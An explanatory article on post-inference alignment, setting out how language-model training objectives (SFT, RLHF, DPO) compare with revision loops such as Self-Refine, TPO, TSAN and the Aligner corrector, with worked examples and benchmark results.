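# Post-inference alignment: revising a model's answers with generated instructions, compared with training the model

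## Ways to change a model's behaviour, and what counts as post-inference alignment

Post-inference alignment improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model first answers a request. Then the same model or another one writes an instruction saying what is wrong with that answer and what to change, and a new answer written to follow the instruction replaces the first. "Alignment", in its usual broad sense, means bringing a model's behaviour into line with what people want, which includes doing a task accurately as well as refusing a dangerous request. The older and more common method is training, in which developers adjust the numbers inside the model until its first answer is closer to what they want.

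### The model as a probability distribution

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration returns a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", and smaller figures for other words. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To generate text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

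$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Running the model, called inference, does not change the weights, so although the same prompt may yield different answers on different draws, training has already fixed the probability of each.

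Anyone who wants better answers from a model can change its weights $\theta$, change the context it conditions on, or leave both alone and change how an answer is sampled or the sampled answer itself. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the first two options. Training searches for better weights, while the paper's method holds the weights fixed and searches for a context $\phi$ that makes the preferred answer more likely under $p(y \mid \phi; \theta, x)$. New weights stay with the model, whereas whatever it picks up from its context is lost when the conversation ends, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

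### Four ways of training

Pre-training, the stage that produces a language model in the first place, consists of next-token prediction over billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Continued pre-training is more of the same on documents that the developer has chosen, say medical journals or a company's manuals. For a document with tokens $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

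$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

The training loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token that came next in the text. The data are plain text and need no labels. Standard training updates every weight. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of new ones.

This loss doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), an earlier draft of the same textbook, gives an example from early work with GPT. Someone asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it produced a similar request about gravity. Pre-training rewards only plausible continuations of the text, and the second request was quite a plausible one.

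Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning, keeps the next-token loss and changes the data. Each example is now a prompt $x$ with a good answer $y$, and the loss counts only the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Writing the answers by hand takes a lot of work. For one part of the Aya collection, 3,000 volunteers, fluent speakers of 65 languages, wrote 204,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Developers more often use templates to convert existing datasets, or have another language model write the examples. A narrow purpose can require few examples. Jurafsky and Martin cite work in which adding 500 safety examples to a large instruction set made models substantially less harmful.

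SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, but its objective has no term for answers to avoid. Preference optimisation adds one. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that an annotator preferred, and an answer $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. Annotators can compare answers that they couldn't write themselves, and ranking four answers yields six such pairs. The preferred answer can still be bad: in one example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the preferred answer to a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie is false. Such data still seem to help, as long as the preferred answer is better than the rejected one.

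Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model $r(x, y)$, which gives an answer a single score. They assume that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so training pulls the winner's score above the loser's. The language model then answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to minimise

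$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y) \right] + \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the negative of the average reward. The second penalizes drift away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, according to Jurafsky and Martin, the model will typically forget what it learned in pre-training as training pushes up its scores on a fairly small body of preference data. Those scores are also only a noisy measure of what people want.

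Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The algebra behind it is short. One can write down the policy $\pi^*$ that minimises the RLHF loss exactly, and turning that formula round expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for $y_w$ and $y_l$ and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the formula for preferences, with the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$, leaves

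$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

averaged over the dataset. Training makes the winner more likely and the loser less so, each relative to the starting model. The data are the same triples as for RLHF. DPO needs two models in memory where PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, needs four, and the model does not have to generate fresh answers during training.

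Current models usually go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, replaces the reward model. This stage teaches models to reason at length before they answer, which makes it hard to define revision cleanly.

### Acting before, during or after decoding

All of this requires access to the weights, suitable data and money for computing. A firm that rents a closed model through an interface has no access to the weights, and fine-tuning can overwrite what the model knew. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) give these reasons in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* for looking at methods that leave the model unchanged. They sort the methods by when each acts relative to decoding, the process in which the model generates its answer token by token.

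Before decoding, a developer can alter only the input. URIAL, one of the survey's examples, puts three worked examples and a system prompt before the user's question, and a model with no alignment training then performs about as well as fine-tuned ones. Other methods in this class retrieve relevant rules, reword the request or screen it for malice. Because these methods change only the input text, they work on any model, open or closed. Pan and colleagues find that they generalise poorly because they depend heavily on a handful of examples or hand-written prompts, and long additions use up the model's context window.

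Developers can intervene during decoding, as the model selects each token. Some methods shift the network's internal states. Others adjust the raw scores that determine the next-token probabilities, for instance by combining them with the scores of a second model that has had alignment training. Others use search. RAIN, for example, has the model evaluate what it has written so far and rewinds if the evaluation is poor. These methods give finer control, but most need access to the model's internals, which closed systems do not offer.

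Once the model has finished decoding, the remaining options are to block the text or correct it. Neither requires access to the model's internals, so these methods again work on any model, but the user waits longer for an answer.

Post-inference alignment is only part of this last class. The survey classifies methods by when they act, so a filter that discards answers and a system that rewrites them are in the same class. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes prompt optimisation from response optimisation. Its definition of response optimisation includes any method that modifies the model's outputs or its raw scores, which combines much of what the survey separates into "during" and "after".

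### Four conditions

A narrower definition has to look at what happens to the draft. A procedure is post-inference alignment when it meets four conditions:

1. A complete draft exists, that is, an answer that could have gone to the user as it stood.
2. A model writes an instruction about that draft, in words, on how to change it.
3. A model produces a new answer under the instruction.
4. The weights of the model that wrote the draft stay fixed.

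The model draws a draft $y_0$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, a model reads $x$ and $y_0$ and writes an instruction $c$, and a new answer $y_1$ is drawn from a distribution that depends on $c$. Li and colleagues' method, TPO, is a clear example. The language model generates several answers, a reward model scores them, and the language model uses the scores to write a critique and suggestions, then answers again, all without changing $\theta$.

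Under this definition, one model may do everything, or a second may write the instruction and a third the revision. Only the drafting model has to stay fixed, so the model that writes the instruction may have been trained for the job. The loop may run once or many times. However, a model must write the instruction for the particular draft. When a user types "shorter, please", the instruction comes from a person, so the exchange is ordinary conversation. If a developer follows every answer with the same stock request to improve it, the process counts only if the model writes out what needs changing before it rewrites the answer.

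"Post-inference alignment" is not a settled term, and it is slightly odd because revising an answer takes more inference. Li and colleagues use both "test-time" and "inference-time" alignment. Pan and colleagues prefer "training-free", and use "post-decoding" for methods that work on finished text. "Self-refinement" is common when one model criticises and rewrites its own work. These labels cover somewhat different sets of methods. "Inference-time alignment", for example, includes system prompts and sampling tricks as well as revision. The similar-sounding "post-training" normally means SFT and preference optimisation, though Jurafsky and Martin also use it for computation at inference.

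### Borderline cases

A system prompt is text that a developer places, unseen by the user, before everything the user types, to set the model's role and tone. The one for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens. A system prompt is an instruction and changes no weights, but it is not post-inference alignment, because it comes before any draft and stays the same whatever the model writes.

Rewriting the user's prompt comes closer to post-inference alignment, because a model may write text for the specific request. BPO, which the survey places before decoding, rewords a request into a form that the answering model handles better. It works from the request, before any answer exists. The distinction is a little less clear in the system that Nakamura and colleagues built. A lightweight model proposes many rewordings, reward models that need little compute estimate how well each would turn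 out, and only the best few go to the large model. Full reward models then score the resulting answers, and the most successful rewording becomes the starting point for the next round. From the second round on, finished answers therefore guide the search. However, the method still doesn't count as post-inference alignment, because the lightweight model writes a new prompt for the large model to answer from scratch, rather than instructions for revising a draft.

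By the same reasoning, Xu, Chang and colleagues' *Safety Context Injection* (2026) does not count as revision, though it resembles it. A guard model or a small analyst agent reads the incoming request and writes a structured report on its risks. The system then either refuses outright or places the report in front of the request and passes both to the protected model. The report is specific, a model wrote it, and the protected model's weights never change. But the report concerns the request, and the protected model has not yet produced an answer to revise.

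Picking the best of several samples (best-of-N) also doesn't count as post-inference alignment, because a reward model chooses the highest-scoring of several existing drafts, often dozens, without generating an instruction or a new answer. This distinction matters because many revision systems include best-of-N as a component. TPO draws several candidates in every round and returns the highest-scoring answer it has seen, so part of any improvement may come from selection alone.

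A filter that only blocks answers also does not count as post-inference alignment. In one of the survey's examples, a language model checks a finished text for harm, but its judgement leads only to a refusal or to no action. The filter would become the first half of a revision loop if its reasons went back to the model as a request for changes and the model rewrote the answer accordingly. ECSO, a method for models that accept images, comes closer to revision. It checks the draft and, if the draft is unsafe, converts the image into a text description and has the model answer again. This changes the input but gives the model no instruction about the draft, so on a strict reading ECSO does not count either.

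Correctors are harder to classify. A corrector is a separate model that developers train on pairs of worse and better answers to turn a draft into an improved version. Aligner is the best-known example, and MetaAligner works similarly. The literature disagrees on whether such a system counts as training. Pan and colleagues list Aligner among training-free methods because the model that wrote the draft is unchanged, while Nakamura and colleagues mark MetaAligner as needing tuning because somebody has to train the corrector. Under the four conditions, a corrector that goes straight from draft to answer falls just outside the definition because it writes no instruction, not because it was trained. Its judgement of the draft stays in its weights, where no one can read it, edit it or give it to a different model. It is still a useful comparison, since it does the same job without the written instruction.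 A corrector that first wrote out its objections and then used them to revise the draft would meet the definition.

That leaves the reasoning model that revises in its own hidden reasoning. Current models write a long chain of reasoning by default before they answer, and in it a model may well set down a complete answer, find fault with it and write another. Functionally this can be the very same work. The case for excluding it rests on what counts as the draft. If $z$ is the hidden reasoning, the probability of an answer is

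$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

so the second thoughts are already part of the distribution that the weights define. The text that the model discards along the way was never an answer on offer to the user. It was an intermediate step in a single run of decoding, and the habit of taking such steps came from training. Someone who cares only about the mental work, so to speak, could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. But a developer cannot switch this kind of revision off and compare the results with the same ease, and cannot supply a different critic or check the instruction before the model acts on it, and those are the things that set a revision loop apart from a better-trained model. It also follows that when someone wraps a revision loop around a reasoning model, the "first" draft may already be a third attempt, and gains that researchers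 measured on models without such reasoning may not carry over.

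## How a generated instruction turns a draft into a revised answer

The simplest revision loop needs one model and three prompts, one each for drafting, criticising and rewriting. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) runs this loop on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 without further training. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used similar critiques and rewrites to make training data, whereas Self-Refine gives the rewritten answer straight to the user.

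### Self-Refine

Let $M(\cdot)$ stand for the text that the model produces when it receives the pieces in the brackets. Given a request $x$, the model writes a draft $y_0$, then feedback $f_t$ on the current draft, then a new draft:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{draft}},\, x)$$

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{feedback}},\, x,\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{rewrite}},\, x,\, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

The three prompts $p$ stay the same for every request of a given kind, and each contains a few worked examples. For each rewrite, the model's input also includes every earlier draft and its feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback includes a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. Self-Refine then normally returns the last version. When a task has several criteria, a rewrite may improve on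 one and get worse on another, so the model also scores each version to help decide which to return.

The examples in the feedback prompt show the model how to pick out a specific part of the draft and propose a specific change. Given a program that added up the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, the model wrote that this was slow and that the formula $n(n+1)/2$ would be better. This feedback was both the critique and the instruction for the rewrite, which was a single line using the formula.

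Madaan and colleagues tested how much the feedback contributes by first replacing it with generic advice, such as making the code more efficient, and then removing it. In sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a text to express the opposite opinion, the score fell from 43.2 with specific feedback to 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. In code optimisation, it fell only from 27.5 with specific feedback to 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 with none.

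Across seven tasks, the loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, with smaller gains after the first round. The gains were largest on tasks scored by someone's preference between two texts. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies 74.6% of the time and its first drafts 25.4%. GPT-4's maths score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths drafts was that everything looked good, which left little to revise. The maths gain rose to more than five points when the model received outside feedback on whether its answer was wrong.

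These models are all long out of date, but a rewrite still depends on identifying what is wrong with the draft. Later revision loops often use a second model for part of this step.

### Test-time preference optimization, step by step

Test-time preference optimization (TPO), the method of Li and colleagues, brings in a reward model and has the language model compare two answers instead of inspecting one. With $N$ answers per round and $D$ rounds, it runs as follows:

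1. The language model writes $N$ drafts. The reward model gives each a score $r(x,y)$, and all of them go into a pool.
2. The software takes the highest-scoring answer in the pool, $y_w$, and the lowest-scoring one, $y_l$.
3. The language model reads the request and both answers and writes a critique, $\ell = M(P_{\text{loss}}(x, y_w, y_l))$, explaining why one won and the other lost.
4. The language model turns the critique into an instruction for improving the winner, $c = M(P_{\text{grad}}(\ell))$.
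5. The language model writes $N$ new answers from $M(P_{\text{update}}(c))$. The reward model scores them, and they join the pool.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat $D$ times, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer in the pool. By default $N$ is 5, and $D$ is 2 for the benchmark tests.

Li and colleagues call the critique a "textual loss" and the instruction a "textual gradient", and they write the instruction as $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial v$, where $v$ is the draft. These terms come from TextGrad, a software framework that Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) presented in *TextGrad*. TPO reuses TextGrad's prompts for steps 4 and 5. Under the step 4 prompt, the model must give only criticism and advice and may not write a new version. The step 5 prompt includes the current text as well as the advice, so the formula with $c$ alone is shorthand. It also includes a warning that the advice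 may be noisy.

The language model never receives the reward model's scores. In one example, four answers to a question about universities for studying robotics scored −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The critique prompt labels the third answer "chosen" and the first "rejected". This shows which answer scored higher, but not by how much or why, so the language model has to supply the reasons itself.

Because every answer stays in the pool, the best score cannot fall. If revision produces no higher-scoring answer, TPO returns an earlier one. This protects the user from a bad rewrite only when the reward model scores it below an earlier answer.

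### A worked case

One of the cases that Li and colleagues print in full starts from the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The highest-scoring draft described five methods in a few sentences each: digging wells, collecting rainwater, finding springs or oases, desalinating seawater and harvesting fog. The lowest-scoring draft was a single sentence about digging a hole and waiting for water to collect in it, or gathering the morning dew.

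In its critique, the model called the long draft comprehensive, detailed and practical. It called the short one oversimplified and added that a hole or morning dew might not be practical everywhere. So far it had explained the verdict but had not proposed any changes to the winning draft.

The model generated an instruction to add real examples of each method, discuss each method's limitations, give further tips (such as water-efficient appliances and recycling systems) and cite sources.

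The revised answer keeps the five methods and most of their wording, and adds an example to each: Bedouin wells, rainwater harvesting in the Negev, an oasis at Petra, desalination in Saudi Arabia and fog harvesting in the Atacama. A new closing passage recommends water-efficient appliances and recycling. The model followed two of its four recommendations, but it cited no sources and added nothing to what the draft already said about limitations. No step in the loop checks whether the new examples are true.

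The revision is more detailed than the draft, but whether it is better depends on who is asking. The model treated thoroughness as the winning answer's strength and generated an instruction to add more detail. That suits a reader with a general interest in arid regions, but advice on appliances is of little use to someone short of water in a desert.

### How far the comparison with gradient descent goes

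Gradient descent, the procedure behind the training methods described earlier, repeats one step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ contains one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training multiplies the gradient by a small number $\alpha$, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights, which moves them in a direction that lowers the loss. TPO has counterparts to most parts of this update.

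| Gradient descent | TPO |
|---|---|
| Weights $\theta$ | The current best draft |
| Loss, a single number | Critique |
| Gradient, one number per weight | Instruction |
| Subtraction | Rewriting under the instruction |
| Learning rate $\alpha$ | No counterpart |

TPO resembles gradient descent in the order of its steps, but it takes no derivatives, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe gradients as a metaphor for feedback in words. TPO also lacks the guarantee that a small enough step against the gradient will lower the loss, which holds in gradient descent when the loss is smooth and its gradient isn't zero. The advice may be wrong, or the model may carry out good advice badly, which is a good reason to write five new answers and score them all.

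Textual feedback also can't be added or averaged the way gradient vectors from different examples can. TextGrad "adds" pieces of feedback by pasting one after another, so the standard mathematical tools for reconciling conflicting gradients do not apply, as Darshan and Divekar (2026) point out in *When Gradients Collide*. They were improving prompts for models that grade text, and when one model had to give feedback on several criteria together, its focus on the task fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Feedback could well lose focus in the same way when an instruction has to make an answer safer, shorter and more accurate at once.

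TPO optimises the context, which is the filled-in prompt $P_{\text{update}}(c)$, instead of the weights. That prompt is used for only one request, and the next user's question starts again from five ordinary drafts.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether feedback in words behaves like a gradient. They studied prompt optimisation, where the loop improves a prompt used for many questions rather than a single answer. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. Wrong labels should ruin a system that follows gradients, but when they gave the feedback model wrong answers to the training questions, the resulting prompts did not perform significantly worse. Asking for a better prompt in one step, with no separate "loss" and "gradient", did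 about as well in most comparisons, though the multi-step method did better in one of the two on logic puzzles. They found no overfitting after a hundred rounds on thirty questions.

They attribute this to the feedback being mostly general advice, such as to reason step by step or not to give up too early, which is useful whatever the right answer is. In TPO the instruction is about one particular answer, so the finding may not apply. Yet the advice in the desert case (more examples, more caveats, more tips, some references) would fit almost any informative answer. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels would test this directly, but Li and colleagues report no such run. Their nearest comparison is a loop that critiques the best answer without showing the model a rejected one. This loop also raised reward scores, but it scored lower than TPO from the second round on and added little on models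 that had already had preference training. So contrasting two answers seems to help more than a general request for criticism does.

### Width against depth

Each round adds $N$ answers, one critique and one instruction to the $N$ original drafts, so the language model generates

$$N(D+1) + 2D$$

texts in all. At the default setting that makes 15 answers, 2 critiques and 2 instructions, or 19 generations for a single reply. The reward model also has to score the 15 answers. The model can write the answers within a round simultaneously, but it cannot write an instruction before the critique, or the next critique before the new answers have their scores. The loop therefore has $1 + 3D$ stages of generation that must follow one another, seven by default.

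A developer with more computing to spend can increase the width $N$ or the depth $D$. On HH-RLHF, a set of prompts for testing helpfulness and harmlessness, Li and colleagues found that widening each round from 5 to 20 answers raised the reward score until it levelled off. Narrow searches could catch up by running longer. Three settings reached comparable scores, and the formula above gives the work that each requires:

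| Setting | Answers | Critiques and instructions | Total generations | Successive stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D=2$, $N=15$ | 45 | 4 | 49 | 7 |
| $D=3$, $N=10$ | 40 | 6 | 46 | 10 |
| $D=4$, $N=5$ | 25 | 8 | 33 | 13 |

The deeper setup here uses a third fewer generations but nearly twice as many sequential stages. Gains shrink with depth, however. The first round brought the largest gain for every model that improved under TPO, and two rounds were enough to raise a model with only supervised fine-tuning to the reward scores of versions with preference training.

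With $D=0$ the loop is plain best-of-$N$ sampling, so comparing TPO with best-of-$N$ tests whether the instructions do anything that more sampling would not. Li and colleagues compared TPO, which generated 15 answers, with the best of 30 and the best of 60, using GPT-4 as the judge. TPO won 65.2% of the comparisons with best-of-30 and 57.5% of those with best-of-60. A plausible reason is that an instruction changes the distribution of answers, making good ones more common in the next round, while best-of-$N$ keeps sampling from the same distribution.

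The second result is weaker than it looks. The prompts were a random sample of 100 from three benchmarks, but it is unclear whether this means 100 in total or 100 from each. If it was 100 in total, the standard error on 57.5% is about five percentage points, so a tie is quite possible. If it was 100 from each, the standard error is about three points. Judges like GPT-4 also tend to favour longer answers, and revisions like the one in the desert example make answers longer.

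Later results on width and depth are mixed. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models competition maths and programming problems. For the same number of solutions, independent attempts beat a chain in which the model saw its previous solution and tried again. On the maths problems, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix flaws in its solution.

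Choosing among the solutions in a chain in the same way as among independent ones narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it. The longer context did not seem to cause the gap, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not change accuracy. However, the solutions in a chain were less varied. When the context included an earlier solution, the models spent less time reasoning and stayed close to that solution, sometimes copying it word for word. On one measure of similarity, where 1 is the maximum, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programming solutions averaged 0.877 when independent and 0.963 in a chain.

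*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite. When an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B answered graduate-level science questions, successive refinement beat a vote among parallel answers by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points with the same token budget. The total budget may explain part of the disagreement. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), splitting a budget across several attempts helps only once each attempt has enough tokens to make progress, and newer models generally gain less from the split. At the highest budget tested on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one. However, that paper compares several attempts with one longer attempt, not with revising an answer.

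None of these experiments combined revision with sampling as TPO does, with a reward model choosing what to revise and each round producing several new answers. Producing several answers per round may offset some of the sameness that Gu and colleagues observed. Still, TPO's evidence that revision rounds are more efficient than extra samples comes from open-ended requests and a reward model's scores. If the first attempt at a maths problem took a wrong turn, starting again may be a better use of the same tokens than revising.

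### Combining candidates instead of contrasting two

TPO uses only the best and worst answers in the pool, and it uses the worst mainly as a bad example. But the worst answer can also contain something useful. When one user asked about AI tools for 2D animation, only the worst answer mentioned Animaker. The revised answer included Animaker and dropped one of the tools from the best answer.

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes TSAN, a method for deliberately combining answers. It is named after self-attention, the operation by which a language model computes numerical weights for the tokens in its context and uses them to mix information from those tokens. TSAN imitates this in prose. The user's request is the "query", and the $k$ highest-scoring answers, pasted into one numbered list, are both the "keys" and the "values". The model first writes a report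 on the strengths and weaknesses of each answer in relation to the request. This report is the "attention score", although it contains no weights. The model then uses the report and the answers to write a single merged answer.

From there the loop resembles TPO. The model critiques the merged answer, turns the critique into an instruction and writes $M$ new answers. The new answers and the merged one are added to the pool. The reward model rescores the pool, and the top $k$ answers go into the next round. After $T$ rounds, the user gets the highest-scoring answer. Each round takes $M+4$ generations, so with four initial drafts, $M=4$ and $T=3$, each reply takes 28.

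Merging drafts can cause problems that revising one answer does not. In one case from Mo and colleagues, a user invites an AI "channeling pure love" to a dialogue in the spirit of Jiddu Krishnamurti and David Bohm. The four drafts are fluent, but the merged answer opens with remarks about having synthesised an output and includes a list of "key features" copied from the report on the drafts. The model's critique identifies clichés and repetition as faults but not the leftover list, and two of the new answers still contain it.

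Benchmark comparisons between TSAN and TPO are mixed. After five rounds with a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had supervised fine-tuning only, TSAN scored 8.5 and TPO 6.0 on Arena-Hard 2, a set of difficult user requests. TSAN also did slightly better on two safety tests. TPO did better in mathematics, with 32.0 to TSAN's 28.2, and had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, with 22.15% to 17.05%. With OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, a more recent open-weight model, TSAN did better on every measure, including Arena-Hard 2, where it scored 82.8 to TPO's 75.2.

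TSAN didn't improve every score. When Mo and colleagues applied it to Qwen-3-Plus, a closed model, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 68.4% to 71.7%, but the length-corrected win rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%. This suggests that much of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

When Li and colleagues ran TPO on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score of its answers fell from round to round. They attributed this to the model's limited ability to interpret and follow written advice. Under TSAN, the same model's scores rose over the first few rounds. Mo and colleagues suggest that a weak model is better at comparing and merging concrete answers than at acting on abstract criticism of its own work. However, they varied only the number of candidates and the number of new answers, which doesn't isolate that explanation from others.

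## Where the judgement in the instruction comes from

In Self-Refine, the model critiques its own draft. In TPO, a reward model picks the better of two drafts, and the language model explains why that draft is better. Both methods produce a paragraph of advice that is only as good as the judgement behind it. That judgement can come from written principles, the model's own assessment, a reward model, an outside check such as a test, or a trained corrector.

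### Five sources

Written principles are rules people write in advance. A critique prompt in the style of Constitutional AI contains a principle and an instruction to find where the draft answer breaks it. Anyone can read and amend the principles, but a model still has to apply them and may miss a violation.

When a model relies on its own opinion to judge a draft, it also supplies the standard. This needs no setup and works for any request. But the same weights produce the draft and the critique, so a misunderstanding in the draft is likely to recur in the critique.

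A reward model brings in an outside standard, learned from annotators' comparisons, but its scores come without explanations.

A developer can check an answer without relying on a model's opinion of it, by running a program against tests, querying a database, or comparing a summary with its source documents. These outside checks can supply facts that the drafting model did not have. But their results may not be specific enough to act on, since a failed test shows that a program is wrong but not which line is at fault.

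A trained corrector takes its judgement from whoever wrote the corrections in its training data, whether people or other models.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked such signals by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests and other checks that run the output, then learned judges such as reward models, and finally the model's own confidence. In their reading of the literature, the systems that improved most relied on signals near the top, though they present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The ranking has no separate place for principles or correctors. A corrector belongs with the learned judges, and a principle is presumably as reliable as whatever applies it.

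Outside checks are reliable, but they cover few tasks. A proof checker can't assess a letter of condolence, and most of what people ask a chatbot can't be tested. Still, one experiment in the survey suggests that even a little outside checking can help a lot. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round restored progress.

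### How Aligner learns to correct

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained a corrector before Aligner appeared, in *Second Thoughts are Best*. They used datasets that pair an immoral response to a situation with a moral one. An algorithm found the minimal series of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the first into the second, and software put those edits into words. They then trained a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters to write the edits followed by the new response, and used reinforcement learning to keep the response relevant. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the model's improvement in moral alignment at 4.85 on one dataset, against 4.20 for a version of InstructGPT nearly four times the size. Because the model writes out its edits first, a person can change them before they take effect. The written edits are close to a generated instruction, although they give no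 reasons.

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops the written edits. Each training example consists of a question $x$, an original answer $y_0$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 questions, mostly from public safety and preference datasets, and had open models such as Alpaca-7B and Vicuna answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They left answers that already met the principles unchanged.

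The corrector $\mu_\phi$ is a language model with weights $\phi$, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Aligner}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_0, x)\right]$$

This is the loss for supervised fine-tuning with the draft added to the prompt. The justification starts from the probability that the drafting model and the corrector together produce $y_c$. That probability is a sum over every possible draft $y$, so it is at least as large as the term for the one draft in the dataset:

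$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_{y} \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y, x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_0, x)\,\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the inequality round:

$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \;\leq\; -\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_0, x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)$$

The last term does not contain $\phi$, so it does not affect the corrector's training. Minimizing Aligner's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the whole pipeline, and does not require access to the drafting model's weights $\theta$. The bound is loose because any particular draft is very improbable, and lowering it does not guarantee that the pipeline's loss falls.

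Before it trains on real corrections, the corrector warms up on triples in which the "correction" is the original answer, so it learns to copy. The idea comes from residual networks, in which each layer passes its input through and learns only what to add. It makes sense for a corrector because most of a decent draft should stay unchanged. Ji and colleagues tried warm-ups on 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data and found that copying first improved the final corrector, although the best amount was hard to predict.

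Ji and colleagues found a direction in the trained corrector's internal activations that controls how much it rewrites the draft. Pushing the activations one way made the corrector copy the draft, and pushing them the other way made it rewrite more than usual. The size of the edits rose almost linearly with the size of the push.

### Why a small model can correct a large one

Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and attached each to eleven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama2-70B-Chat. They argue that correctors can be this small because the draft already contains the knowledge needed to answer. The corrector only has to recognise and change what is unsafe or unhelpful, which is easier than answering from scratch.

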